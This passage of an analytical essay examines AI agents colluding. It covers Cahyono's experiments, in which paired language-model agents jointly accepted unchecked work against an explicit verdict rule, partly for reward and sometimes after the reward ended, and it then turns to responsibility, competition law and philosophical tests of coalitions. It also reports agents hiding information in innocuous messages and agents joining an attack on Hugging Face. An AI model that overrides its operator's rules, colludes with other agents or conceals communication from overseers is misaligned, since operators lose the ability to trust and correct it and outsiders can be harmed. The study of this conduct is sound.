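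The reward encouraged the opposite. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, reproduces the instructions, under which an agent earns 10 points if its own verdict matches the truth and another 10 if its partner's does. Both agents therefore always earn the same amount. If 90% of the work is correct, an acceptance is right nine times in ten and a rejection once in ten, so each agent can expect the following number of points:

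| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 18 | 10 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 2 |

Rzeczpospolita reports that across ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, both agents accepted at some point in 94% of the series. Joint acceptance became the norm in 79% of the series and happened in 66% of all rounds. It is less surprising that the agents broke the rule so often given that accepting earns an agent 8 more points whatever its partner does. Members of a cartel are tempted to cheat one another, but these agents were not, and they didn't need a promise from anyone.

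The agents reached this point in three ways, and the most common way varied by model. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents agreed openly in 90% of cases, reasoning in their messages that since the full log wouldn't fit, both should accept and collect the points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually imitated the other (62.5%). The first accepted, the pair earned points, and the second then lowered its own standard. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly decided separately to ignore the rule, without discussing it (68%). One Qwen 3.8 agent wrote in its private reasoning that it had been instructed to reject, but would treat the instructions as a guideline because the reward depended on accuracy.

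The newspaper exaggerates when it describes the agents as approving reports blindly. They couldn't see the full log, but they did read their partner's summary, which can be good evidence. In one exchange that Cahyono prints, an agent explained that a password checker wrongly rejected a valid password of exactly eight characters, and pointed to the comparison in the code that caused the bug. When Cahyono blocked all messages in a later test, agents with a history of accepting did so in only 4 of 60 verdicts.

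The agents also rarely helped their partners when it wasn't in their own interest. In another of Cahyono's tests, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received the complete log, and told it that its partner would lose 10 points if it honestly answered no. The agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but none lied to the auditor. They rarely accepted work that a partner admitted might be wrong, even when the partner asked for it as a favour. These tests used only GPT-6 Luna and ten saved histories, so other models may be more willing to cover for a partner.

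### After the reward ended

Cahyono's main experiment tested what keeps this behaviour going. It used code-checking tasks and three models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each pair played until both agents had accepted in the same round twice. Cahyono saved 15 of these histories for each model and continued each one several times, changing one thing each time. Because every version began with the same history, differences between them were probably due to the change.

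| Rounds in which both agents accepted | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
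| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both agents' memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most pairs kept accepting when they had nothing to gain. Even the fall to 56% with GPT-6 Luna could be due to chance, because only 8 of its 15 histories showed a decrease. The penalty had little effect until a message explained its purpose, and then it had a large effect on only one model.

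When one agent was replaced, there were no joint violations, because a joint violation required both agents to accept and the new agent always rejected. But the agent that stayed still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. An operator who watched only for joint violations would have missed this and thought the problem was solved.

When the reward continued, pairs often resumed accepting together soon after one agent was replaced. GPT-6 Luna pairs did so within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with one new agent, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always resumed accepting together, whether one agent was new or both were. When the new agent ran on a different model, the pair still resumed in 69 of 90 runs.

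Wiping both agents' memory was more effective. The pairs then rejected everything, as pairs that had never received a reward did. Removing only part of the memory was unreliable because the models differed in what they depended on. GPT-6 Luna stopped accepting when it lost its past messages, while DeepSeek kept accepting after losing any one part. In a small trial with five histories, GPT-6 Luna agents that could remember only their last five rounds gradually stopped accepting as the rewarded rounds dropped out of their memory.

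Finally, Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit in a message, and planted faults in one agent's work. The partners caught nearly all the faults, accepting faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

The results may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, since Cahyono studied only pairs that had begun accepting within ten rounds. The behaviour also depends on the task. In a smaller trial with database questions, GPT-6 Luna pairs accepted in only 1 of 25 rounds once they knew the reward had stopped.

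### How far an impossible rule explains the result

Cahyono regards accepting a summary as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody could follow, but thinks it becomes harder to justify when it continues without the reward. The experiments only partly support the first claim. Pairs that never received a reward faced the same impossible rule for 450 rounds and never accepted a summary together, so the rule alone didn't cause the behaviour.

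The reward alone didn't cause the collusion either. When Shi, Zhang and Yang paid Gemini 3.7 Flash agents for accepting work whether or not it was correct, collusion fell from 72% to zero, according to Rzeczpospolita. The agents seem to have broken the rule only when they could believe they were serving its purpose, which was to judge the work correctly. They may also have recognised payment for mere acceptance as a bribe or a test.

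Once the channel was repaired and the log could be sent, an agent that rejected faulty work was both obeying the rule and giving the correct verdict. The test therefore shows that these agents hadn't become careless, but it doesn't show that they would follow a rule again when doing so lost them points.

Cahyono's criticism of the later behaviour is also open to question. After the reward stopped, the log still didn't fit, and a summary was as good evidence as before. If it was reasonable to rely on summaries in the fifth round, the loss of the reward didn't make it unreasonable in the sixth. A better criticism is that, from the beginning, an agent could always obey the rule by rejecting, even though the rule made it impossible to approve anything. The instructions also put compliance before reward, since they told agents to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy".

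A human inspector might face the same problem if her employer told her to approve a boiler only after reading a gauge that wasn't there. She could refuse to approve it, or report that the gauge was missing and give an opinion based on other evidence. But she shouldn't sign as though she had read the gauge, because the people who use the boiler will rely on her signature. The agents' acceptances were misleading in the same way that her signature would be, though the agents had fewer options than she would. The published instructions mention no way to ask the operator to change the rule.

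The operator wrote a rule that nobody could satisfy and then rewarded agents for breaking it, and so deserves much of the blame for what happened in this game. The mistake is realistic, because many workplaces have safety rules that staff can't follow while still meeting their targets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and that many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. Hugging Face took no part in the test or in setting those tasks.

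An operator's mistake may excuse an agent for failing the operator, but it doesn't excuse the agent for harming strangers, who didn't make the mistake and couldn't have corrected it.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

The shopkeepers in the earlier example let the same chatbot set their prices, and all ended up overcharging. Each had asked only for good profits, and the chatbot would have refused to lead a cartel. It isn't obvious whom the customers should blame. Philosophers call this kind of problem a responsibility gap.

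The argument for such a gap assumes that people are to blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it. No shopkeeper chose the prices in the other shops or knew how the other chatbots would respond, and the developer couldn't predict what the model would charge in a town it had no data about. The chatbots did set the prices, but blaming them seems out of place if they can't understand what they did wrong, feel regret or repay anyone. On this argument, the customers have suffered something that would be a serious wrong if people had arranged it, but nobody is to blame. Steiner's view that exploitation needs no intention would let them call it exploitation, but they still wouldn't know who owed them money.

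One reply is that the argument demands too much foresight. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a crowd can be at fault for a bite without knowing in advance whom the dog would bite. Since at least 2020, researchers have been publishing experiments in which pricing programs overcharge, and regulators now warn about it. A large retailer that lets a model set its prices without checking the results can't claim that nobody could have known. The reply is less convincing for a shopkeeper who can't test the software and doesn't know what rival shops use.

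Another reply is that someone can owe compensation for a harm without being to blame for it. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong, because the employer chose to run the business this way and takes the profits. Regulators are leaning towards this answer for software. In *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority says that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do. But the DRCF, to which four regulators belong, also warned in April 2026 that autonomous systems were making it less clear who is liable, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

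Making owners pay for harm can deter it even if nobody is to blame. A cartel costs the buyers 22.5 a round and gains the three sellers 9 between them, so the sellers would lose money if they always had to compensate the buyers in full. If the buyers failed to notice some rounds, the cartel would be unprofitable only if they recovered their losses in more than 40% of rounds. That threshold would rise to 50% if buyers could claim only for units they actually bought, because they would then recover 18 a round. Silent coordination is hard to prove, so compensation alone may not be enough to deter it.

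A defender of the responsibility gap can accept all this and still object that people who have been wronged often want someone to admit fault as well as pay, and an owner who pays as a matter of policy admits nothing. The best answer may be that the fault lies in the earlier decision to use a system whose actions nobody was prepared to answer for. Someone is responsible for that decision even when nobody is responsible for the harm itself. But blaming everyone who buys ordinary software in good faith would be unfair, so this answer supports blaming only those who could have understood the risk.

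Responsibility is also hard to assign when more agents contribute to a harm than were needed to cause it, even when all of them are human. Suppose five reviewers vote on a faulty software update, three approvals are enough to release it, and all five approve it without checking. Each can truthfully say that the update would have gone out anyway, since four approvals would have remained. If people were responsible only for what would not have happened without them, nobody would be responsible for the release.

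The Shapley value gives a more sensible result. In any order of voting, the third approval releases the update. Each reviewer comes third in one fifth of the possible orders, so each is responsible for a fifth of the damage. But this split measures only how much each approval contributed. If one reviewer had reason to suspect the fault and the others didn't, that reviewer deserves more of the blame.

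It also makes sense to divide responsibility according to what each party could have known and changed. A developer can run copies of a model against each other before release and see whether they drift towards high prices, which a single shopkeeper cannot do. The deployer controls the agent's instructions, and Fish and colleagues found that two ordinary-looking prompts led to noticeably different prices. The principal can see the profits and ask where they came from. The deployer and the principal are usually the same person in a small shop, but in a large company they may be in different departments with no contact with each other.

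Holding the agents themselves responsible is less useful, at least for now. The remedies that worked in Cahyono's experiment were wiping both agents' memory and repairing the channel, and only the people in charge of the system could do either.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Competition law already holds firms responsible for the conduct of their staff and software, but the main prohibitions apply only if competitors have agreed on something. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. The UK's equivalent, the Chapter I prohibition, covers agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination that still involves more than firms acting alone.

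The CMA sets out four ways in which algorithms might support collusion, following the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke. Competitors may agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two sellers of posters on Amazon did in a case the CMA decided in 2016. They may also pass confidential information to each other through a shared pricing service. Both fit existing law well, because investigators can find the agreement or the exchange of information. The other two may involve no agreement for investigators to find. In one, firms use programs that predictably follow rivals' prices and punish price cuts. In the other, advanced systems learn to coordinate although nobody intended it.

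Shi, Zhang and Yang's findings show how awkward this is. An investigator who read the Gemini agents' messages would find an explicit deal. One who read the Claude agents' messages would find none, although their operator received the same unchecked work. In Cahyono's experiment, pairs were equally likely to continue after the reward stopped whether or not they had begun with an explicit agreement. The agreement made a difference only when Gemini agents lost their past messages. Pairs with an explicit agreement then still accepted together in 96% of rounds, compared with 22% for the others.

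Courts still have good reasons to require an agreement. Sellers have to watch each other's prices to compete, and two honest petrol stations on the same road will often charge the same. A judge can order firms to stop meeting or sharing data, but can't sensibly order them to ignore what their rivals charge. The requirement also protects firms whose prices are high for other reasons, such as poor trading, as with the GPT-5.4 and Gemini agents in the auctions of Struski and colleagues. A columnist in Mint argues that with autonomous agents, the danger now is that legal doctrine may reach too far.

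The requirement to prove an agreement worked better when only people set prices. Human competitors struggle to keep prices high for long without talking, so a law against talking prevented much of the harm. Software may be able to coordinate without communicating, and if it does communicate, people may be unable to read the messages. The CMA mentions an experiment in which agents told not to share information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. A PYMNTS article adds that when agents bargain with one another for their principals, for example over the last seat on a flight, they may reach cartel-like results in private exchanges that leave no record. A test like Tran and Yu's, which reveals whether agents punish a price cut, could show coordination without any messages, but existing law would still require proof of an agreement.

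### The rules in force

Recent American cases are about shared data. In the RealPage case, the Justice Department objected to the sharing of landlords' confidential information and to software features that limited price cuts. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to set rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. The company must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

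The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) sets out a similar settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords' managers. It would forbid the company to agree with competitors, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product. The word "tacitly" widens what counts as an agreement but doesn't remove the need for one. Willow Bridge could also go on using public information, including advertised rents. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment saw nothing confidential except their own records, so two landlords' programs that learned to keep rents high in the same way would not obviously break these terms.

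California has gone further, but its law still requires an agreement or coercion. The California Legislature's *AB 325*, in force since January 2026, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. An algorithm is "common" if it has at least two users and relies on competitors' data, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains. A chatbot that several shopkeepers happened to use might meet that definition, but the shopkeepers would still not be part of a conspiracy. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a separate provision forbids coercing another business into adopting an algorithm's recommended price, but agents that coordinate silently don't coerce anyone.

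The law's more important change may be to what a plaintiff must allege at the start of a case. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint now needs only to make a conspiracy plausible, and need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, describe this as a lower pleading standard for the same prohibited conduct. The lower standard matters for software because customers can usually see only the prices, while the firms hold the prompts and the agents' records. A customer whose complaint survives may get to see this material, but must still prove a conspiracy to win.

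In the UK, a firm can break the law without being told that its software draws on a rival's secrets. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says it may be enough that the firm could reasonably have expected this, and that suppliers of pricing services can also be liable. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, the CMA began investigating in March 2026 whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared confidential information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, which is also under investigation. Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* reports that the European Commission has indicated that it has several investigations into algorithmic pricing under way.

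The CMA also advises firms to consider putting explicit rules against collusion in the instructions they give language models. That may be worth doing, but the written constitution in *Institutional AI* made almost no difference on average, so a firm would still have to check the prices its agent charges. In October 2026, the DRCF's members issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to AI agents, announced in the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*.

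Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can also open a market investigation and try to remedy weak competition without establishing whether the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. It could therefore act against silent coordination even if nobody was to blame. But it would be acting to improve competition, so customers who had already overpaid might still have no one to claim compensation from.

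## Tests for judging a coalition

When a court finds that firms made an agreement, it establishes that a coalition exists, but not that its members did anything wrong. Farmers who sell their milk jointly have made an agreement, and many people think they should be free to. Moral philosophers have proposed several tests for telling acceptable coalitions from wrongful ones. The tests give different answers mainly because they compare a coalition with different alternatives and take different people into account. These differences are easiest to see when the tests are applied to the same cases.

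### Four coalitions

Engineers A and B earn 90 as a pair and leave out C, although all three together would earn 100. Three sellers form a cartel, which raises their combined earnings from 27 to 36 and cuts their buyers' surplus from 40.5 to 18.

The next coalition consists of a hundred identical small farms with little bargaining power. They sell milk to the only dairy in their region, which resells it abroad for 12 a unit. Each further unit costs a farm more to produce, so a higher price brings out more milk. Together the farms supply 6 units at a price of 6, and 8 units at a price of 8. The dairy pays the same price for every unit, so buying more raises the price of all of them. It therefore earns the most by buying only 6 units at 6, even though it could resell more at a profit. If the farms agree to sell nothing for less than 8, the dairy can no longer lower the price by buying less.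 It still gains 4 on each unit, so it buys all 8.

| | Units sold | Dairy earns | Farms earn together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms sell separately | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Farms agree a floor of 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Farms agree a floor just under 12 | almost 12 | almost 0 | almost 72 | almost 72 |

Without the floor, the dairy does to the farms what the cartel does to its buyers. Each takes 36 of a possible 72, leaves the other side 18 and wastes the remaining 18. The Capper–Volstead Act of 1922 lets American farmers market their produce together, though the Secretary of Agriculture can step in if they raise prices unduly.

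The last coalition is a climate club. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries that cut their emissions should charge a uniform tariff on imports from countries that don't. Suppose there are ten countries, and cutting emissions costs a country 4 but brings all ten, including itself, a benefit of 1 each. If all ten cut, each gains 6. A country that stays out while the other nine cut gains 9, so every member has a reason to leave. A tariff that costs an outsider 4 reduces that gain to 5, so joining becomes the better choice. These figures ignore what the tariff costs or earns the members. In Nordhaus's own model, the only stable coalitions without penalties cut emissions very little, while small tariffs could keep a large coalition with deep cuts stable.

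### Adding up gains and losses

Utilitarians judge a coalition by how it changes the total welfare of everyone it affects. If money measures welfare, the cartel is wrong because it lowers the total from 67.5 to 54. The farms' price floor is right because it raises the total from 54 to 64, and the climate club is right because it raises the total from 0 to 60. The engineers' pair is better than no work at all, but it earns 10 less than all three could earn together, so it is wrong if working together was a real option.

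A total doesn't show how people share it. By this measure, the best price floor is the one just under 12, which leaves the dairy with almost nothing. Many utilitarians answer that distribution matters because a pound does more good to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose a person's welfare is the square root of their income. Total welfare is then 17.3 if the three engineers split the money equally, 13.4 under the pair's division of 45, 45 and 0, and 11.9 under a three-way split of 98, 1 and 1. Admitting C on bad enough terms can therefore produce less welfare than leaving C out, even though it brings in more money.

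The same reasoning could justify a cartel of the poor. The sellers gain 9 and the buyers lose 22.5, so if a pound did the sellers more than two and a half times as much good as it did the buyers, the cartel would raise total welfare. But if the buyers simply gave the sellers 9, it would help the sellers just as much and save the buyers 13.5. A utilitarian has to judge whether anyone is likely to make such a gift.

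### Harm compared with what?

A different test protects each outsider separately. The members may do as they like as long as they make no outsider worse off, and their own gains, however large, can't justify an exception. The difficulty is in defining "worse off."

| Outsider | Gets now | Gets if nobody cooperates or trades | Gets in another possible baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer C | 0 | 0 | 33.3 if all three work and share equally |
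| The cartel's buyers | 18 | 0 | 40.5 if the sellers compete |
| The dairy | 32 | 0 | 36 if the farms sell separately |
| A country outside the climate club | 5 | 0 | 9 if the club charges no tariff |

If the baseline is a world without any dealings, none of these coalitions harms anyone. That baseline is too lenient, since a trader who charges a dying hiker $1,000 for water would also count as harmless. If the baseline is the figures in the last column, every coalition does harm, including the farms' coalition, which leaves the dairy 4 worse off.

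Someone who wants to condemn the cartel and excuse the farms needs a baseline that treats the two differently, and the obvious choice is competition. If many dairies competed for the milk, they would bid the price up to 12 and earn nothing, so a dairy that still earns 32 has lost only part of the advantage it had from facing no rivals. But this baseline includes a judgement about what buyers and sellers are entitled to, so it isn't a neutral description of what would otherwise have happened. That judgement determines whether the cartel is condemned and the farms excused.

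The climate club raises the same issue more sharply. The outsider's 9 comes entirely from cuts that other countries paid for, so it is hard to see why the outsider should have a right to all of it. Yet the club could leave some outsiders worse off than if there were no club. A cold country that gained only 0.2 from each cut would get 1.8 from the nine members' cuts and lose 4 to the tariff.

The test can also be too strict. Few people would forbid two sellers from sharing a cheaper factory just because a rival would be worse off, so a workable version has to specify which losses count.

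### What nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists try to settle what people are entitled to by asking which rules they could all accept. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Applying this test means comparing the strongest objection any one person has to a principle with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternatives.

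C can object to a principle that two people may always leave out a third, because it leaves C with nothing. A and B could keep 45 each and give C the remaining 10. They would lose nothing by including C on those terms, so it is hard to see how they could reasonably reject a principle that required it, unless they had some reason to avoid C's company. Under a principle requiring an equal split, A and B would each lose 11.7 and C would gain 33.3. C still has more at stake, but A and B can add that people need some control over whom they work with and on what terms. Under Scanlon's test, C therefore has a strong claim to be included and a weaker claim to an equal share.

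The cartel is a difficult case because comparing people one at a time seems to favour the sellers. If 1,000 buyers share the loss of 22.5, each loses 0.0225 a round, while each seller would lose 3 by competing. The usual reply is that a principle applies generally. If everyone may fix prices, a person who sells in one such market and buys in 200 gains 3 as a seller and loses 4.5 as a buyer. That person can reasonably reject a general permission to form cartels, but this reply works only if cartels are common.

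Scanlon doesn't measure objections in money alone, so comparing losses one by one doesn't necessarily favor the dairy, even though it loses 4 and each farm gains only 0.14. Each farm's income has risen by more than three quarters, from 0.18 to 0.32, and the dairy is objecting to the loss of profits that came from the farms' dependence on it.

Poor countries have the best objection to the climate club. Suppose cutting emissions would cost one poor country 9 instead of 4. Joining would leave it with 1, so it stays out, pays the tariff and gets 5, the same as each of the nine members. If each member instead paid it 0.5 to join, all ten would end up with 5.5. The poor country can reasonably reject a club that relies on the tariff alone, because these payments would make everyone better off. A rich outsider has no such complaint, because not cutting would save it 3 and deprive the others of 9.

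### Choosing without knowing one's place

Another form of contractualism uses the veil of ignorance, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar idea in the 1950s. Behind the veil, someone who might be any of the three engineers has an equal chance of getting 45, 45 or 0 if two may exclude the third. The average is 30, while an equal split among three guarantees 33.3. Even someone indifferent to risk would therefore prefer the equal split, and someone who dislikes risk has a further reason to choose it.

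Harsanyi thought that a person behind the veil should maximise average welfare, while Rawls thought they should choose the rules under which the worst-off do best. Both would include C here. If C were so disruptive that all three together earned only 84, an equal split would give each 28. Harsanyi would then prefer the pair if we count money as welfare, because the average across all three people would be 30. Rawls would still include C, because the worst-off person would get 28 rather than 0.

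They agree about the other cases. The cartel lowers the average, and it also hurts the worst-off if the buyers are the poorer side. The price floor raises both the average and the income of the farms, which are the poorest. Both would approve of the climate club, and more so if it included payments to the poor country.

The veil's weakness is that somebody has to decide who stands behind it. If only the three sellers stood behind it, they would choose the cartel, because it gives each of them 12 instead of 9.

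### A contract for mutual advantage

Rawls and Scanlon assume that people want to treat each other fairly, an assumption David Gauthier tried to do without in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that even people who take no interest in one another would accept moral limits, because everyone gains by dealing with partners who can be trusted to respect those limits. He also restricted the position from which people may bargain. Under his version of the Lockean proviso, nobody may improve their own situation by making another person worse off than that person would have been without them.

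A and B pass easily. If they did not exist, C would still earn nothing.

Whether the cartel makes buyers better or worse off depends on whose absence we imagine. If all three sellers were absent, buyers would have nothing, so the cartel as a whole makes them better off. If only one were absent, the other two might have competed, and the buyers' surplus would have been 32 instead of the 18 they get with the cartel. By this comparison, each member makes buyers worse off. Since Gauthier's contract is between individuals, judging the members one at a time seems the better reading.

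Unfortunately, the farms also fail the test on that reading. If one farm disappeared and the other 99 sold separately, the dairy would earn about 35.6, more than the 32 it gets under the price floor. The dairy passes, because without it the farms would have no buyer. The proviso alone seems to favour parties that are strong without having to combine.

Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains is more favorable to the farms. He thought rational bargainers would minimize the largest concession anyone has to make, measured as a proportion of what that person could claim. The dairy and the farms can produce 72 together and nothing apart, so the rule gives each side 36. A floor that brings the farms 32 is within that share, but one that brings them almost 72 exceeds it. The three engineers all have the same claim, so the rule implies an equal split among them, but only if A and B have agreed to bargain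 with C.

The climate club also passes. Each member's emissions cut benefits the outsider by 1, and that member's share of the tariff harms the outsider by about 0.44.

The best-known objection to Gauthier is that if moral rules rest on mutual advantage, nobody has a reason to make a contract with people who are too ill or disabled to contribute, so the rules give those people no claims. Gauthier accepted this consequence. He wanted to find the rules that people would have reason to follow even if they didn't care about each other, and he allowed that affection could lead them to do more. A defender can add that most people who cannot bargain have relatives or friends who can, and who will insist on protection for them. But this helps only people who have such relatives or friends, and depending on someone else's affection for protection is worse than having a claim to it.

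### If everyone did the same

Another test is based on the question "what if everyone did that?", which John Roemer made precise in *How We Cooperate* (2019). When people are in the same position, a simple Kantian equilibrium is the choice that each would most like everyone to make. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each person considers changing only their own choice.

If each of the three sellers supplies q units, each earns q(12 − 3q), which is highest when q is 2. So sellers who reason this way will each supply 2 units and charge the cartel price without communicating. Three copies of a well-meaning pricing agent might do the same.

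The answer changes if the group includes buyers as well as sellers. If everyone sells in one market and buys in many others like it, a rule that every seller should supply 2 units costs people more as buyers than it gains them as sellers. They would most like each seller to supply 4 units, which cuts the margin to zero and raises the combined gain of buyers and sellers to 72. The reasoning is the same in both cases, but the first group contains only people who gain from high prices. Kant would hardly have allowed the buyers to be left out, since he required people to consider what they could will for all rational beings.

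Each of the ten countries would most like all ten to cut emissions, because it would then get 6 instead of 0. Even the country with a cost of 9 would gain 1, but the cold country that gains 0.2 from each cut would lose 2, so it would not want everyone to cut. Each farm would want all the farms to hold out for almost 12. Including the dairy doesn't change the best quantity, though it gives a reason to share the proceeds. A and B form a pair that leaves out a third person, and all three people cannot belong to such a pair at once. If they took turns being left out, each would average 30 instead of 33.3.

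### Paying people what they contribute

Many people think fairness means getting out what one puts in. The Shapley value is the most developed version of this idea, and its attraction is that it follows from a few simple conditions. As de Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, explain, Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies these four:

1. Efficiency: the players divide the whole payoff of the grand coalition.
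2. Anonymity: a player's share doesn't depend on their name.
3. Additivity: if the same players play two games, each player's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two.
4. Null player: someone who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

In 1985, H. Peyton Young replaced two of the axioms behind the Shapley value, null player and additivity, with the condition that a player's share depend only on their own marginal contributions, and arrived at the same rule.

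This test distinguishes the cartel from the farms without appealing to competition, provided that buyers count as players. A farm's milk adds value only if the dairy has already joined, which happens in half of all joining orders. The farms' fair share is therefore half of 72, or 36, and the price floor of 8 gives them slightly less. In the cartel's market, a buyer adds value if at least one of the three sellers has already joined. The buyer and the three sellers are each equally likely to be first of the four, so this happens three times in four. The buyers' share is therefore 54 and the sellers' is 18, which is half of what the cartel takes.

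The test is less useful to engineer C. If all three work together, C's share is 33.3. But Shapley's conditions govern how a group that has already formed divides its payoff, so A and B can accept all of them and still exclude C, dividing 90 equally.

The null-player condition is harder to accept than the others. Suppose a fourth engineer, D, is too ill to work. D adds nothing, whatever order the engineers join in, so A, B and C get 33.3 each and D gets nothing. The condition rules out any appeal to D's needs. In 1994, Nowak and Radzik proposed the solidarity value, which credits each new arrival with the average marginal contribution of everyone in the group at that point. D would then get about 17 and the others about 28 each. The two rules use the same figures and differ only in whether working together creates a duty to people who cannot work.

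Another problem arises when coalitions affect outsiders. A player's contribution to a group then depends on where that player would go after leaving it, and de Clippel and Serrano separate the loss of the player from the effect of the player's joining a rival group. With such effects, conditions like Young's no longer single out one rule, though they sometimes still give one answer. In the public-good game where an outsider gets 9 for doing nothing, every rule that meets de Clippel and Serrano's basic conditions divides the 24 into 7.5, 8 and 8.5. In the climate club example, which has ten identical countries, efficiency and anonymity alone give each country 6, so an outsider with 9 has more than its share.

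### Agents that care about their friends

Some computer scientists have tried to build moral concern into the agents that form coalitions, rather than judge the coalitions from outside. *Altruistic Hedonic Games* (Kerkmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) starts from a model in which every two agents are either friends or enemies. An agent values a group at n points for each friend in it, minus one point for each enemy, where n is the number of agents in the game. The paper then defines three degrees of altruism. A selfish-first agent considers its friends' values only to break a tie. An equal-treatment agent gives its own value and its friends' values the same weight, and an altruistic-treatment agent puts its friends' values first.

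Kerkmann, Nguyen and colleagues open with an example in which agent 1 is friends with 2, agent 2 is also friends with 3, and 4 has no friends. If agent 1 thinks only of itself, it doesn't care whether 3 or 4 joins it and 2. An altruistic agent 1 prefers 3, because 2 does. Altruism here gives agent 1 a reason to leave out 4, the agent with no friends. Kerkmann, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that "empathy among friends" might be a better name for this kind of altruism.

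It isn't always good for friends either. In an example by Rothe and Schlotter (2025), in *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, four agents consider leaving a fifth, e, whose only friend is d. These are the values that follow from their definitions:

| | All five together | The four leave e |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 9 |
| b and c | 14 each | 15 each |
| d | 14 | 9 |
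| e | 2 | 0 |

A selfish d would stay with e, because it would lose a friend by leaving. An altruistic d might instead judge a group by the least happy member among itself and its friends, which is one version of equal treatment. When all five are together, that member is e, at 2. Once the four have left, e is outside d's group and no longer counts, so the least happy is d itself, at 9. The altruistic d therefore abandons its friend because the friend is unhappy. Rothe and Schlotter show that the four would break away under both this rule and the version that puts friends first.

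*Altruism in Coalition Formation Games* (Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe, 2023) removes this flaw by letting agents care about all their friends, including those outside their coalition. Agent d then compares the 2 that e gets in the group with the 0 that e gets alone, and stays. The newer model also rules out a case the earlier one allowed, in which an agent could prefer an arrangement that left it and all its friends worse off.

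Enemies still matter only as a nuisance. The model also cannot represent engineer C, who wants to work with people who don't want to work with C. In the model, friendship is always mutual, so an agent that nobody wants to work with doesn't want to work with anyone either, and is happiest alone.

In both models, there is still always a way to group the agents so that no single agent wants to move. One such grouping puts every agent with at least one friend together and leaves the friendless on their own. If agents are selfish-first, some grouping is also safe from breakaway groups. Kerkmann and colleagues show that when agents are more altruistic, the natural candidate for such a grouping can fail. In a game with ten agents, agent 8 leaves with two friends who gain 7 points each, although agent 8 loses 4 and another friend, left behind, loses 8. *A Simulator for Hedonic Games* (2017) listed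 as an open question whether the more altruistic versions of the original model ever lack a grouping that is safe from breakaway groups.

Even when such a grouping exists, recognising it may be impractical. Rothe and Schlotter prove that checking whether any group would break away is coNP-complete for the two more altruistic kinds of agent. This means nobody knows a method that is quick for every large set of agents, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An operator who builds considerate agents may therefore be unable to tell whether some of them would break away.

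### Rules for leaving and joining

The French research project ETHICAA took a different approach. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, describe values as rules about which moves between groups an agent regards as desirable. A division into groups is stable if no such move remains. They define three values:

1. Liberty: an agent may move if this makes nobody worse off in the group it joins or the group it leaves. They base this on sources such as the French Declaration of 1789, which defines liberty as doing anything that does not harm others.
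2. Altruism: an agent moves if this makes at least one other agent better off and no other agent worse off, whatever it does to the agent itself.
3. Hedonism: an agent moves if it gains and so does everyone it joins or leaves. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, and comes from a maxim by Chamfort about enjoying oneself and pleasing others without harming anyone.

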